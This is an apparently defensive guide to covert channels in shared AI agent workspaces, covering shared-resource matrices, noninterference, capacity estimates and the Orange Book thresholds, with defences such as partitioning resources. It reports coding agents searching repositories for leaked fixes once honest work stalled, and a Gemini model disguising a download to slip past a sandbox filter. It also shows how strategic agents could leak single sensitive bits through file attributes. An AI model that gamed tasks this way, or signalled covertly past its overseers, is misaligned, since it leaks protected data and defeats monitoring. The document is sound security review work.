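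Changes in score are weak evidence about this. An agent may come across the fix while reading the history for ordinary reasons, and the Qwen models in Gupta and colleagues' experiment were told to read it.

Gui gave nine models 20 tasks from three large projects, including Linux, in a read-only container with the later history removed and the network blocked. He counted attempts to find the fix in later versions, in Git's internal storage or elsewhere on the disk, but not routine reading of the history, even if it could have turned up later commits. Nearly every model made such attempts, though rarely on the easier tasks and typically after an honest effort had stalled. One DeepSeek model reasoned that benchmark builders sometimes leave the fix in the repository, and then searched for it.

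These models were probably looking for the answer, since idle curiosity would not explain why their searches depended on difficulty. They may have wanted a high score or just a working program, since a developer fixing a bug may also be glad to find an existing fix. Gui believes that models learned the habit in training environments that leaked answers. His experiment doesn't test this, but *Maco-RL* and *Avalon-M1* both describe such leaks.

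Opus 4.8 was the exception in Gui's experiment. Its only flagged behaviour was inspecting packages on a task that called for it, and Gui concludes that recent Claude models no longer have the problem. Cursor's audit suggests otherwise, since the same model looked up the fix online in more than half of its runs. The tasks, prompts and network access all differed, so good behaviour in one setting is weak evidence that a model will behave well in another.

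A clear rule against shortcuts makes agents much less likely to attempt them. *Shortcutting the Fix* (Ludwig, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) tested three open models on a multilingual version of SWE-bench, with the later history removed and no network access. Under the standard prompt, which neither allowed nor forbade looking for existing solutions, a panel of three language models found attempted shortcuts in 59% to 91% of runs. When the prompt told agents to work out the solution independently and ruled out other sources, the range fell to 9–14%. These rates include rebuilding a fix from memory of the training data, which Gui counts as honest work. The drop suggests that the models mostly treated existing answers as fair to use unless told otherwise.

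Destefanis and Aste describe the opening of the test decoys as reward-seeking, which is reasonable, but the other files had legitimate uses. Each agent needed the parts of the specification that were in the other agents' prompts, and the file describing the run listed who was responsible for what. The study gives no evidence of deception, because the agents broke no stated rule and did not hide what they had read.

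To show deception, researchers would need a clear prohibition, a record of what the agent did, and a misleading account of it from the agent. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) provides the first two by placing real solutions and tests in a monitored directory and varying how explicitly the prompt forbids using them. Researchers could look for the third by comparing the agent's final report with the monitoring record. Dan and colleagues describe one run that comes closer to deception than the others. A Gemini model disguised a request for an outside download as permitted traffic, and the sandbox refused it. The disguise could only have fooled a network filter, and the paper doesn't say whether the model mentioned the disguise when reporting its work.

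## Finding the file attributes that can carry a signal

Even a clean workspace has files with names, sizes and timestamps, and the agent changes these as it works. Anyone reviewing the agent's access therefore has to find which attributes one party can change and another can see. In the early 1980s, most analysts of secure computers searched for such attributes by intuition, and the existing formal methods depended on particular specification languages. Kemmerer's *Shared Resource Matrix Methodology* (1983) proposed a systematic search that works on a plain English description of the system, a formal specification or program code.

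### Building a shared resource matrix

A shared resource is anything that more than one process, or running program, can read or change. Kemmerer breaks each resource down into attributes because two processes may see different aspects of it. For example, one process may see only a file's size and another only whether someone has locked it. The analysis has five steps:

1. List the operations that processes can perform, such as reading, writing and locking a file.
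2. List the attributes of every shared resource. The operations and attributes form the two sides of a table.
3. Mark each cell R if the operation reads the attribute and M if it modifies it. In an English description, words such as "if" and "checks" usually indicate a read, and words such as "set" and "replace" a modification.
4. Add indirect reads. Suppose that logging in reads the password file and then updates a list of active users. A command that reads the list may reveal something about the passwords, so it gets an R for the password file too. The analyst repeats this step until it adds nothing new.
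5. Take each attribute that has both an R and an M, and label every way of reading it. The read is *legal* if the two processes may communicate anyway, *useless* if it tells the reader nothing new, and *same process* if the sender and receiver are one. Anything left is a *potential* channel.

The matrix quickly eliminates attributes that no process can change or no process can read. For the rest, the analyst must work out whether one process could force a change that another would detect, and whether the two could coordinate. Kemmerer writes that this takes "imagination and insight", so the method is only partly mechanical.

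### A worked example

Kemmerer demonstrates the method on a small system with eight file operations. In this system, permission to read a file is separate from permission to write it, so a process may be able to change a file it cannot read. A process must lock a file before writing to it, and it cannot lock a file anyone has open for reading.

The write operation changes a file's contents only if the current process holds the lock. It therefore reads whether the file is locked, who locked it and which process is running, as well as the new text in the process's buffer. The fourth step adds two indirect reads, the process's permissions and who had the file open, because whether the process could lock the file depended on both.

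Five attributes have both an R and an M. Two of them, the file's contents and the process's buffer, involve only one process or a permitted flow. The table shows Kemmerer's labels for the other three.

| Operation that reads the attribute | Who locked the file | Who has it open | Whether it is locked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write | Same process | Useless | Same process |
| Read | Legal | Same process | Legal |
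| Lock | Useless | Potential | Potential |
| Unlock | Same process | Useless | Same process |
| Open | Legal | Useless | Legal |
| Close | Legal | Useless | Legal |
| Ask whether the file is locked | Useless | Useless | Potential |
| Ask whether the file is open | Useless | Potential | Useless |

The read operation is marked "legal" for the lock's owner because only a process with write permission can lock a file, and the reader can already see whatever that process writes there. The lock operation is marked "useless" in the same column because it indirectly reveals only that the process that last unlocked the file had also locked it, which is always true.

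The potential channel in the "who has it open" column is the file lock that Lampson described. An analyst using the matrix finds it by routine checking, which is the method's main advantage over intuition.

A more detailed description of the same system can reveal more attributes. When Kemmerer moved from English to a formal specification, the answers to the two questions became an attribute that was missing from the first matrix. In any real program, the list of processes that have a file open also has a maximum length, and the error when the list is full may create another channel.

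### Potential and real channels

A potential channel becomes a real one if there is a workable way to use it. Gligor gives examples from Secure Xenix, a version of UNIX built to keep data of different classifications apart. Each file opened used up an entry in the system's file table, and another process could detect when none were left. Starting a new process also changed the table, but only by increasing a count inside an existing entry. That didn't affect how many entries were left, so the other process couldn't detect it that way. An analyst can rule out this false candidate by listing the count as a separate attribute.

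An operation may also have different effects in different circumstances. In UNIX, the create operation reduces the number of further files the disk can hold, but only if no file of that name exists. If one does, the operation empties it and frees disk space instead. A matrix that marks "create" as modifying both attributes is correct, but the analyst can't tell from it when each change happens.

Sorting real channels from potential ones takes manual work. Gligor considers this manageable because a system typically has several orders of magnitude fewer potential channels than information flows.

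### Upgraded directories

The secret directory inside an unclassified one, mentioned earlier, is called an upgraded directory. It is the standard example of how an ordinary rule can reveal information across a boundary.

Gligor explains why an unclassified user has to be involved. Removing a directory changes its parent, and the security policy lets a process remove it only if the process has the same level as the parent. A secret-level user can therefore fill and empty the upgraded directory but cannot remove it. An unclassified user has to try to remove it, and learns that the directory isn't empty if UNIX refuses.

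In a shared resource matrix, the attribute is whether the directory is empty. Creating or deleting files in it modifies the attribute, and trying to remove the directory reads it. The channel is labeled "potential" because information is not allowed to flow from secret to unclassified. Gligor also calls the channel noiseless, because the two parties can use a private directory that nobody else's activity affects.

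The channel in this example comes from a combination of steps, none of which is a mistake on its own. The refusal protects users from deleting files by accident, and the level check stops secret processes from changing unclassified directories. Closing the channel could break programs that rely on the refusal.

On Linux, the `rmdir` command fails if a directory isn't empty. Suppose a company lets a housekeeping agent remove old client folders but doesn't let it look inside them. When a removal fails for this reason, the agent learns that the client still has files there. This is a leak if the policy forbids the agent from knowing which clients are active, and harmless otherwise.

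### A checklist for a workspace

A reviewer can list the attributes of a modern file system along one side of a matrix. *Covert Channels* (Young, 2015), a set of university lecture slides, does this for a file's existence, owner, name and size. The following checklist covers more attributes and describes how Linux and similar systems usually behave. "Look up" means asking the system about a file by its path, which requires access to the folders on that path but not permission to open the file.

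| Attribute | Who can observe it | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | Anyone who can look up the file, even without permission to list the folder | Anyone who can create or delete files in the folder |
| Name | Anyone who can list the folder | Anyone who can create or rename files in the folder |
| Size | Anyone who can look up the file | Anyone who can write to the file |
| Order in a listing | Anyone who can list the folder | The file system or the listing program, though the order may depend on names and times that users affect |
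| Timestamps | Anyone who can look up the file | The system, in response to users' actions; the owner can also set some of them directly |
| Permissions | Anyone who can look up the file | The file's owner and the administrator |
| Locks | Any process that tries to take a conflicting lock | Any process that can open the file and lock it |
| Free space | Anyone who can query the disk or write to it | Everyone who stores files on the same disk or shares the same quota |
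| Log entries | Anyone who can read the log | The program that writes the log, the parties whose actions it records, and anyone who can edit the file |

An attribute only matters if the policy forbids information from flowing between someone in the second column and someone in the third. The reviewer therefore needs to go through the checklist once for each forbidden flow. File services may add attributes, such as the name of the last person to edit a document. Young points out that each matrix applies only to the system it describes, because the same operation may behave differently on another system.

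Error messages need particular attention because they can reveal whether a file already existed. Young discusses an operation that creates a file if the name is free, otherwise does nothing, and doesn't report which happened. Afterwards the user knows that the file exists but not whether it existed before, so the operation doesn't get an R for existence. Anthropic's reference version of its memory tool reports an error when the name is taken, so its create operation does get one. DeJong's *A study of covert channels in a trusted UNIX system* (1995) likewise searched Sun's Trusted Solaris for channels by looking at the observable effects and error conditions that arise when processes at different levels share internal databases.

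Permissions can reveal information even to someone who never displays them. Young describes a case where a file's security level carried the information while its contents stayed the same. The other party could infer the level from whether it could open the file.

Suppose the company with the accounts agent and the press agent moves both from separate virtual machines to one computer to save money. Each agent has its own user account and its own folder, inside a parent folder that both can list. Neither agent can look inside the other's folder, so the names and sizes of the files there are hidden. But the press agent can still see the accounts agent's folder and its modification time, which changes when someone adds, renames or deletes a file directly inside it. The press agent can also query the free space on the shared disk. Both attributes are potential channels, because no information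 is allowed to flow from the accounts agent to the press agent.

In the original arrangement, the press agent couldn't see the accounts folder at all. Free space would still be on the list if both virtual machines stored their files on one network drive with a common quota.

The matrix also lists operations, and this list is easy to make too short. Gligor reports that about ten to forty UNIX operations could change or read a typical covert-channel attribute. An agent with a shell can use any operation the operating system allows its account, so the handful of tools in the harness's documentation is not a complete list.

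### Noninterference

The matrix depends on the analyst's list of attributes, whereas noninterference is defined by what the observer sees. SRI, the research institute where the theory originated, describes one domain as noninterfering with another if none of its actions "can influence subsequent outputs seen by the other domain".

Gligor gives the formal definition that Goguen and Meseguer published in 1982. It treats the system as a machine that receives inputs from processes and returns an output to whichever process sent each input. Let X and Y be two processes, and let w be a sequence of inputs that ends with one from Y. Y(w) is the output that Y receives from that last input, if the machine was in its initial state when the sequence began. The expression w/X means the same sequence with all of X's inputs deleted. X is noninterfering with Y if, for every possible w that ends with an input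 from Y,

Y(w) = Y(w/X)

Deleting X's inputs tests whether Y could tell that X had done anything. If Y would receive the same answer with or without those inputs, the answer contains no information about X.

The upgraded directory fails this test. Let X be the secret process and Y the unclassified one. X puts a file in the directory, then Y tries to remove the directory and receives an error. If X's input is deleted, the directory is empty and Y succeeds. Y's output differs between the two cases, so X interferes with Y. One such sequence disproves noninterference, but a proof of noninterference must cover every possible sequence.

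The definition uses whole sequences because an effect may be delayed. If an agent's activity appears only in a report that another agent reads the next morning, checking only the next output would miss it.

Nobody can check every sequence, so in 1984 Goguen and Meseguer proved the unwinding theorem, which lets an analyst check single steps instead. The theorem groups together all system states that Y cannot tell apart, either now or through anything it does later. X is noninterfering with Y if and only if every input from X leaves the system in the same group.

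The result depends on what counts as Y's view. Young notes that including system flags in the view covers channels that use them, and including the clock covers timing channels. The proof doesn't cover anything left out of the view. Realistic systems have so many observable elements that noninterference is very hard to achieve. Some interference is also harmless. For example, an encrypted file changes when the secret inside it changes, but an observer without the key may learn nothing useful from the change.

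Few systems are completely deterministic, and agents are particularly difficult to test because a language model may work differently on the same task twice. Two runs can therefore differ for reasons unrelated to the other agent. A tester can avoid some of this variation by replaying a fixed list of file operations for the observing party, once with the other agent's recorded operations and once without them. Matching results would be evidence only about the sequences tested.

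### Flow analysis of code

A third method traces the flow of information through a program's code or formal specification, one statement at a time. Gligor distinguishes direct flows from those that depend on a condition. If a program copies b into a, information flows from b to a. If it uses the value of v to decide what to store in w, information flows from v to w, even though it never copies v.

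The analyst gives each variable a security level and requires that information flow only to a variable whose level is at least as high as the source's. A tool turns each flow into a formula and tries to prove that the flow follows this rule. Any formula it cannot prove may indicate a covert channel, and a person has to examine it.

Flow analysis finds every flow that leads to a channel in the code or specification it covers, but it also reports many harmless ones. One reason is that variables inside an operating system often have no fixed security level. In one of Gligor's examples, modelled on a Secure Xenix operation for message queues, the tool could not prove that a flow was legal because the variables' levels depended on which process made the call. But the code checked each caller's permissions before allowing the flow, so no illegal flow could occur.

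These three methods need different information. A reviewer can fill in a matrix from a manual, but flow analysis needs code or a formal specification. Noninterference needs a precise model of the system's states and of what each party sees. Gligor considered noninterference best for showing that trusted processes are isolated from each other, and less suitable for the core of an operating system, where many variables are shared. Millen recalls that programmers disliked writing formal specifications, so the flow-analysis tools that required them saw little use. The matrix was more popular because people could apply it with only a summary of the system's commands, though Millen adds that this was not recommended.

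### How complete the searches were

The published results, which Gligor collected, show errors in both directions. Flow analysis of SCOMP, a secure computer made by Honeywell, left 68 formulas that the tool could not prove, but only 14 of them corresponded to covert channels. Another tool reported 117 illegal flows in a twenty-line program, and 116 of them were false.

False reports take time to examine, but a manual search can also miss real channels without any sign that it has. For three file-system variables in Secure Xenix, Gligor compared a matrix based on the reference manuals with an automated analysis of the source code. The analyst using the manuals had missed about half of the relevant operations for one variable and a third for another. Even for operations that the manuals did connect with these variables, more than half of the matrix entries came from the code analysis.

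A more careful analysis of the Secure Xenix source code, done by hand and taking account of its permission checks, required two programmer-years. A tool by He and Gligor later automated much of this work and avoided the false reports. However, it needed different components for other programming languages and other systems' security rules, and people still had to separate real channels from potential ones.

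Formal specifications could also be incomplete. SCOMP's developers compared their specification with the finished code and found that it didn't cover a significant amount of the code, including performance monitoring, debugging and audit logs, which they had considered irrelevant to the security policy. Gligor warns that such code may contain variables that provide additional channels.

Timing channels are even harder to find. Kemmerer presented the matrix as a method for finding both storage and timing channels, and used it in his paper to find a channel through a shared processor. Gligor accepts that the matrix applies to both types in principle, but concludes in an appendix that it is no better for finding timing channels than checking system calls one by one without a method. When his guide appeared in 1993, there was no accepted method for finding all timing channels.

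A claim to have found every channel can therefore be convincing only if it is limited to a defined part of a system. The strongest claim in Gligor's guide is that source-code analysis finds all potential storage channels in the code examined, and this does not cover channels through hardware. Kemmerer says that his method increases confidence that every channel has been found but does not guarantee it.

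Most people who review an agent have less to work with than the Secure Xenix analysts. They may have the product's documentation but not all of its source code, and the agent can run many other programs through the shell. The product's defaults may also change after the review. A reviewer can reasonably report the channels found by a search, along with the attributes searched, the product version and the policy in force. The report should include the matrix and identify which entries came from manuals, code or tests. Gligor ruled out undocumented searches because an evaluator has to be able to repeat the search on examples of their own choosing.

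## Estimating how much a channel can carry and how much is tolerable

A search may turn up more channels than anyone can close. According to Gligor, most decisions about a known channel depend on how fast it can carry information, so the reviewer has to estimate each channel's rate. The reviewer must then decide what rate is tolerable, based on the secrets in the workspace and how long they stay valuable.

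### Capacity

A channel's capacity is the highest rate at which it can carry information without error, measured in bits per second. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Security engineers often say "bandwidth" instead of "capacity", which Gligor calls an abuse of terminology because bandwidth is measured in hertz.

The formal definition counts the different transmissions that fit into a given time. Let N(t) be the number of distinct transmissions that take exactly t seconds. A receiver who can tell them all apart learns log2 N(t) bits from each one, because n yes-or-no answers can distinguish 2^n possibilities. Capacity is the number of bits per second that this approaches as the transmissions get longer:

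C = lim (log2 N(t)) / t, as t → ∞

If a channel has two signals and each takes one second to send, there are 2^t possible transmissions lasting t seconds, so its capacity is 1 bit per second.

If one signal takes one second and the other takes two, every transmission of t seconds starts either with the short signal, which leaves t − 1 seconds, or with the long one, which leaves t − 2. The number of possible transmissions is therefore N(t) = N(t − 1) + N(t − 2). This is the rule for the Fibonacci numbers, which grow by a factor of about 1.618 at each step, so the capacity is log2 1.618, or 0.69 bits per second. A sender who used both signals equally often would average 1.5 seconds per signal and achieve only 0.67 bits per second, so reaching capacity requires using the short signal more often.

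Millen published a method in 1989 that applies this idea to real channels. The time a signal takes often depends on the one before it, because the attribute may already be in the right state. The method therefore gives the channel two states, 0 and 1, and uses four measured times. Let a be the time for a signal that leaves the channel in state 0, c for one that moves it from 0 to 1, b for one that moves it from 1 to 0, and d for one that leaves it in state 1. Let F(t) be the number of transmissions of t seconds that start in state 0. The first signal either keeps the channel in that state or moves it to state 1, so

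F(t) = F(t − a) + G(t − c)

Here G(t) is the number that start in state 1. By the same reasoning,

G(t) = F(t − b) + G(t − d)

Over long periods, both counts grow in proportion to x^t for some number x. Substituting this into the two equations leaves

(1 − x^(−a)) × (1 − x^(−d)) = x^(−(b + c))

The capacity is log2 x, using the largest x that solves the equation.

### Why the estimate assumes ideal conditions

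Unlike the upgraded directory, many channels are noisy. Free disk space, for example, changes whenever anyone saves a file, so the receiver may misread a signal. The sender can add redundant signals so that the receiver can correct errors, but sending them takes time and lowers the rate of useful information.

Other processes can reduce a channel's rate by up to about 75%, but the reduction depends on the machine and how busy it is. A reviewer who counted on it would underestimate the channel when the machine is less busy. Gligor therefore advises reviewers to assume that there is no noise and that only the sender and receiver are running. The estimate also leaves out the time the sender and receiver need to coordinate, because they arrange this privately and the reviewer cannot predict it. The result is an upper limit, and actual leakage may be much slower.

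The measurements should use the fastest operations that can actually drive the channel. For example, the UNIX operation that changes a file's size runs faster when it enlarges a file than when it shrinks one. But enlarging a file this way doesn't change the number of free disk blocks, so the faster time would be wrong for a channel that depends on free blocks. An estimate that is too low leaves a secret exposed, and one that is too high may lead administrators to slow the system down unnecessarily. Results also depend on the system's configuration, such as the amount of memory, so Gligor says the configuration should be recorded and the measurements should be repeatable.

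Unless the harness prevents the agent from running code, the reviewer should time how fast a program can perform file operations in the workspace, rather than how fast the agent makes tool calls. A language model may take several seconds to choose each call, but a single call can start a program that performs thousands of file operations.

### A simple formula and two historical estimates

Tsai and Gligor published a simpler formula in 1988:

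B = b / (Tr + Ts + 2Tcs)

- B is the estimated maximum rate.
- b is the number of bits that each signal carries, normally 1.
- Tr is the average time the receiver needs to read the attribute, including any preparation.
- Ts is the average time the sender needs to set the attribute.
- Tcs is the context-switch time, which the processor needs to change from one process to another. It counts twice because control passes from the sender to the receiver and back.

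The averages cover the same four transitions as Millen's method, but the formula assumes that the sender uses 0s and 1s equally often.

Gligor applied both methods to two channels in Secure Xenix, running on an IBM PS/2 Model 80 with a context-switch time of 3 milliseconds. One channel used the inode table, where the system keeps an entry for each file in use. When the table is full, nobody can open another file. The other used an upgraded directory, where a failed attempt to remove the directory shows that it isn't empty.

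| | Inode table | Upgraded directory |
|---|---|---|
| Ts | 3.05 ms | 13 ms |
| Tr | 12.1 ms | 1,730 ms |
| 2Tcs | 6 ms | 6 ms |
| Total time per bit | 21.15 ms | 1,749 ms |
| Rate by the simple formula | 47.28 bits per second | 0.572 bits per second |
| Published rate by Millen's method | 47.63 bits per second | 0.512 bits per second |

The simple formula divides 1,000 milliseconds by the total time to get the rate. The inode table channel is fast because opening a file took 12 milliseconds and closing it took 0.2. Removing a directory took 180 milliseconds when it succeeded and 3,020 when it failed, perhaps because the designers had added a delay to the error. Creating a directory took another 260 milliseconds.

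The two results for the upgraded directory are inconsistent. Gligor writes that Millen's method always gives the maximum attainable rate, but here it gives a lower rate than the simple formula, which assumes that 0s and 1s are used equally often. With the same timings, the maximum cannot be lower than the rate under that assumption. Solving Millen's equation with the guide's timings reproduces 47.63 for the inode table but gives about 0.74 for the directory, so the published 0.512 must come from different timings or a mistake.

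The corrected figure is about 30% higher than the simple estimate. In Gligor's experience with Secure Xenix, the methods differed by at most 20% when 0s and 1s took similar times, and Millen's method gave higher rates when the times were very different. The simple formula is therefore good enough for a first estimate, but it can understate the rate when one symbol takes much longer than the other.

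### Several channels at once

Two parties may be able to use several channels together, which Gligor calls aggregation. In serial aggregation, the sender changes several attributes before the receiver takes its turn, so they spend less time on context switches. In parallel aggregation, several senders and receivers work at the same time on different processors. As an approximation, Gligor sets the context-switch time to zero in both cases and adds the rates of parallel channels.

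Without context switches, the simple estimate for the inode table rises from 47.28 to 66 bits per second. The estimate for the upgraded directory hardly changes, because file operations take up nearly all of its time.

The US government's evaluation criteria didn't require designers to add up the capacity of separate channels, so a system could keep every channel under a limit and still exceed it in total. Teams of agents make this more likely, since they can run many processes at once. A shared folder may also contain thousands of files, each with its own name, size and timestamps. Estimating a total for each forbidden flow is safer than judging each attribute separately.

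Transient channels carry a fixed amount of information and then disappear. A rate per second is of little use for assessing them, and Gligor warns that they matter if the amount is large. For example, if a harness deletes the workspace after each run, the reviewer needs to know how much another party could learn before the deletion.

### The Orange Book's thresholds

The US Department of Defense proposed limits in the 1980s in its evaluation criteria, which are usually called the Orange Book. A section titled *A Guideline on Covert Channels* gives three rates:

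- Above 100 bits per second, a channel's capacity counts as high. Many computer terminals ran at about this speed, and the department thought it inappropriate to call a system secure if it could leak information as fast as a common device normally displayed it.
- Below 1 bit per second, a channel is acceptable in most applications. Every multilevel system has some slow channels that are deeply ingrained in its design, and removing them could be very expensive.
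- Above 0.1 bits per second, the system should be able to audit the channel's use wherever possible, so that administrators can detect a significant leak.

Under Gligor's stricter summary of the guideline, designers should eliminate channels above 0.1 bits per second where they can, reduce the rest to 1 bit per second or less where possible, and audit any that stay above 0.1. They may ignore channels below 0.1 bits per second.

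By these standards, the inode table channel was too fast to accept without further work. All three estimates put the upgraded directory channel between 0.1 and 1, so the inconsistency in the guide doesn't change how designers should handle it.

The following table shows what the thresholds mean in practice.

| Rate | Amount in one day | Time to leak a 64-bit key |
|---|---|---|
| 100 bits per second | About 1 megabyte | Less than 1 second |
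| 1 bit per second | About 11 kilobytes | 64 seconds |
| 0.1 bits per second | About 1 kilobyte | 10 minutes 40 seconds |

Gligor admits that the two lower thresholds "are not justified based on any specific policy". The stated reason for the highest is a comparison with the equipment of the time. Common devices are now millions of times faster, so the same comparison would allow far more leakage today, even though passwords and medical diagnoses have not become longer.

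### Satellite images and encryption keys

Gligor argues that nobody can choose sensible limits without knowing what information the system will process, and gives two contrasting cases.

One system processes classified satellite images of crops. Each image has 512 × 512 pixels of 8 bits each, or about 2.1 million bits, and an application may include up to 10,000 images. A covert channel of 10,000 bits per second, a hundred times the Orange Book's "high" rate, would take about 200 seconds to leak one image. It could leak up to 18 images in an hour, less than 0.2% of the collection, and would need 24 days to leak them all. Gligor considers this threat negligible because an audit would very probably detect a channel that ran that long. He would let administrators ignore channels of 10,000 bits per second or faster in this setting. However, the Orange Book required only that systems be able to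 audit covert channels, so his argument holds only if someone checks the logs.

The other system generates 64-bit encryption keys that remain valid for a login session of about eight hours. A channel of 0.1 bits per second can leak a key in under 11 minutes, leaving the key exposed for most of the session. An audit is also less likely to catch such brief use of the channel. Gligor therefore suggests a limit of 0.002 bits per second, at which a key takes almost nine hours to leak.

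The limits in the two cases differ by a factor of five million. For a secret that is useful only when complete, a rough limit is its size divided by the time for which it stays valuable. A 64-bit key that is valuable for an eight-hour session, or 28,800 seconds, has a limit of about 0.002 bits per second. A 256-bit access key that an agent uses for 90 days would need a limit of about 0.00003 bits per second. If the administrator replaced that key every hour, the limit would rise to 0.07. These limits are somewhat too high, because someone who has most of a key can guess the rest. Once 32 bits of a 64-bit key have leaked, about 4.3 billion possibilities remain, and a computer can try them all.

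The tolerable rate also depends on who might receive the information. Gligor would accept channels of 1,000 to 10,000 bits per second on some systems where everyone is cleared for at least Secret information and the only risk is a leak from Top Secret to Secret. The same rate could be unacceptable if uncleared users shared the machine.

The fastest channel is not always the most dangerous. Channels through a shared processor could carry 5 to 300 bits per second on the workstations of the time, much more than the upgraded directory. But they were harder to use, because the parties had little control over scheduling and background processes caused noise. The upgraded directory is noiseless, but this also makes an audit more likely to identify its use correctly, and the risk of detection may deter people from using it.

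### What current standards ask for

Current standards let each organisation set its own limit on covert-channel bandwidth. NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020) adds three options to SC-31, the covert-channel control described earlier. An organisation can test some of the channels to see which are exploitable, reduce their bandwidth to values it chooses, and measure selected channels in the system's operating environment. NIST warns that laboratory measurements may differ significantly from those in actual use, and that covert channels usually cannot be completely eliminated without a significant loss of performance.

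NIST considers covert channel analysis worthwhile where information could flow between security domains without authorisation, as in a system that holds export-controlled information and connects to outside networks. An agent with confidential files and internet access is in a similar position. The August 2025 update to NIST's control catalogue did not change SC-31, which covers this analysis, and NIST (2025) left the default baselines unchanged, so the control remains optional.

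The Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating security products, treats covert channels as "illicit information flows". Common Criteria (2022) offers four requirements that the author of a product's security specification can choose from:

- The product limits the capacity of specified illicit flows to a stated maximum.
- It limits some flows in this way and prevents others completely.
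- It allows no illicit flows that would circumvent the policy.
- It monitors specified flows when they exceed a stated maximum.

The author has to supply the maximum, so two products can meet the same requirement with very different limits. A buyer therefore needs to check the figure in the specification as well as the certificate.

Common Criteria's *Part 3* (1999) required developers to search for covert channels under each information-flow policy, estimate their capacity from worst-case scenarios, and state assumptions such as processor speed and memory size. The search could be informal, systematic or exhaustive, depending on the level of assurance, and evaluators tested a selection of the results. Products without an information-flow policy were exempt. These rules are still a useful model for a report on an agent, because readers can repeat an estimate only if they know its assumptions.

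### When a single bit is enough

Limiting a channel's capacity helps prevent harm if a slower leak does less damage. Schroeder de Witt argued in June 2026 that a slower leak need not do less damage when the sender is strategic, meaning that it can reason about what its signals will achieve. His argument is conceptual, and he did not test it experimentally.

In Lampson's example, a service can leak a customer's data to its owner through the bill. If the bill comes from a complicated proprietary program, the customer cannot write it herself and can check only that the amount is roughly plausible. She can still estimate the most the owner could learn by multiplying the capacity of each bill by the number of bills.

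A strategic program might use this capacity to leak the most harmful part of the customer's data, which an ordinary program has no reason to do. It may not need to agree with the owner beforehand on what the signal means, because general knowledge may be enough for both to identify which fact would do the most damage. Similarly, two people who lose each other in a city may both go to the main station. Game theorists call such an obvious choice a Schelling point. If both parties expect the signal to answer the same question, the channel needs to carry only the answer. One bit may be enough for a question such as whether the customer is likely to default on a loan.

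The accounts agent from the earlier example might know whether the company's profits fell last quarter, which could be worth a lot to an investor before the results come out. The answer is one bit, so it would leak in ten seconds at 0.1 bits per second, and in just over eight minutes at 0.002 bits per second, the rate that protects an encryption key for a working day. Keeping the total below one bit over eight hours would require a limit of about 0.000035 bits per second, and even then the investor might be able to guess with better than even odds.

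Schroeder de Witt is concerned that a limit on the amount of information sent doesn't guarantee a limit on the harm, because the sender chooses which information to keep according to the harm it will do. He accepts that using shared knowledge to send a very short code is only compression, but thinks this objection doesn't address his concern. Lampson's approach already allows for any code, and its limits on the amount of information remain correct.

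Researchers in quantitative information flow already treat some bits as more important than others, measuring leaks by their value to an adversary. Schroeder de Witt acknowledges this, but points out that in these models the analyst decides in advance what is valuable. Strategic agents can decide for themselves, using shared knowledge that the analyst may not have.

He gives three conditions under which a limit on capacity still supports a conclusion about harm. At least one of them must hold:

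1. The sender is not strategic.
2. The parties lack the shared knowledge or other means of coordination to settle on a harmful fact.
3. The remaining capacity is lower than the entropy of the most harmful fact available to them. Entropy is the average number of bits needed to convey something, given what the receiver already knows.

The condition that the sender is not strategic holds for side channels, where nobody is trying to send anything. Side channels can still do harm, since a growing file called "closing checklist" can reveal a merger by accident. The condition is hard to establish for a covert channel, because language models can often recognise which facts are sensitive, and planted instructions could direct an agent to leak them even if it has no wish to.

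The condition about coordination is also uncertain. Schroeder de Witt cites studies in which language models reliably settled on the same obvious choices in coordination games. Preliminary work suggests that their success depends on shared files or other artefacts, repeated interaction and common knowledge. These findings make his assumption plausible, but they don't show that agents would use a real channel in this way. An attacker who can plant instructions can name the fact in them, so the parties don't have to guess.

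The entropy condition depends on the secret, and the relevant capacity is the total over the time the channel is open. A fact that is equally likely to be true or false has an entropy of one bit. If the receiver is already 99% sure, the entropy is 0.08 bits. A random 64-bit key has an entropy of 64 bits, and no sender can shorten it. Gligor's limit for keys therefore still holds against a strategic sender, as long as the key is the only secret that matters.

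The older reasoning also works where harm is spread over many bits, as Schroeder de Witt accepts. Suppose a database holds 100,000 customer records of 1,000 bits each, and the main danger is that someone will sell the records in bulk. At 0.1 bits per second, leaking the whole database would take about 32 years, and leaking even 1% of the records would take almost four months. A strategic sender could leak the most valuable customers' records first, but no single answer could replace the remaining records.

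But the same database may contain a short secret, such as whether a particular politician is a customer. The reviewer therefore has to consider what a receiver could want to know, as well as how much data there is. Gligor's conclusion about the satellite images holds if an adversary wants a large share of them, but a commodity trader might want to know only whether a country's harvest had failed. A program able to work that out from the images could send the answer almost instantly at 10,000 bits per second.

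For a short secret like this, Schroeder de Witt concludes that only removing a channel, not just slowing it, would meet the entropy condition. He also doubts that anyone can find and remove every channel between capable agents. He therefore recommends designing systems so that remaining leaks cannot cause unacceptable harm, though he admits that it is far from clear how to control what agents know in common.

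## Closing and slowing channels, and testing the result

A reviewer who has found a channel and estimated its rate can close it, slow it down, or leave it open and monitor its use. Gligor recommends closing a channel where possible and slowing it otherwise. Monitoring deters misuse only if the misuse would appear in the logs.

Proctor and Neumann argue more strongly for closing channels, because noise and delay only postpone a leak. In one of their examples, a channel delivers one bit about every 17 minutes, and each bit has a 25% chance of being wrong. Someone who receives the answer to a yes-or-no question repeatedly and goes with the majority can be 99% sure of it after about five hours. Slowing a channel therefore helps protect only short-lived secrets.

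### Dividing a shared resource

The most direct remedy is to stop programs from sharing resources. If two programs draw memory from one pool, each can learn something about the other's use when the pool runs out. A designer can close this channel by giving each program, or each security level, a fixed share in advance. Gligor warns that some shares may then go unused while other programs run short of memory, which can slow the system significantly.

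Some UNIX programs find their message queues and shared memory through a common set of names. According to Gligor, designers can give each security level its own set of names without a significant loss of performance.

Other resources cannot be split this way. A machine's processors may all share one connection to memory, called the bus, and no program can have a private piece of it. Designers can instead divide its use by time, letting programs run simultaneously only if they have the same security level. When the waiting programs all have different levels, all but one of the processors are idle. Gligor suggests letting administrators switch this mode on and off.

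Proctor and Neumann looked for less wasteful ways to divide a resource. In *delayed allocation*, a higher level may borrow what a lower level isn't using, and the lower level can always take it back. The lower level must not be able to tell whether the resource was on loan, so the system has to hand over free resources as slowly as borrowed ones. In *manual allocation*, an operator changes the shares from time to time, using information from outside the system, such as the day's planned work. The operator must not go by the current load, because a hostile program could be producing it.

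Borrowing works only if information is allowed to flow from the lender to the borrower. Two agents that must not learn anything about each other need shares that are fixed or changed manually.

### Changing what the system reveals

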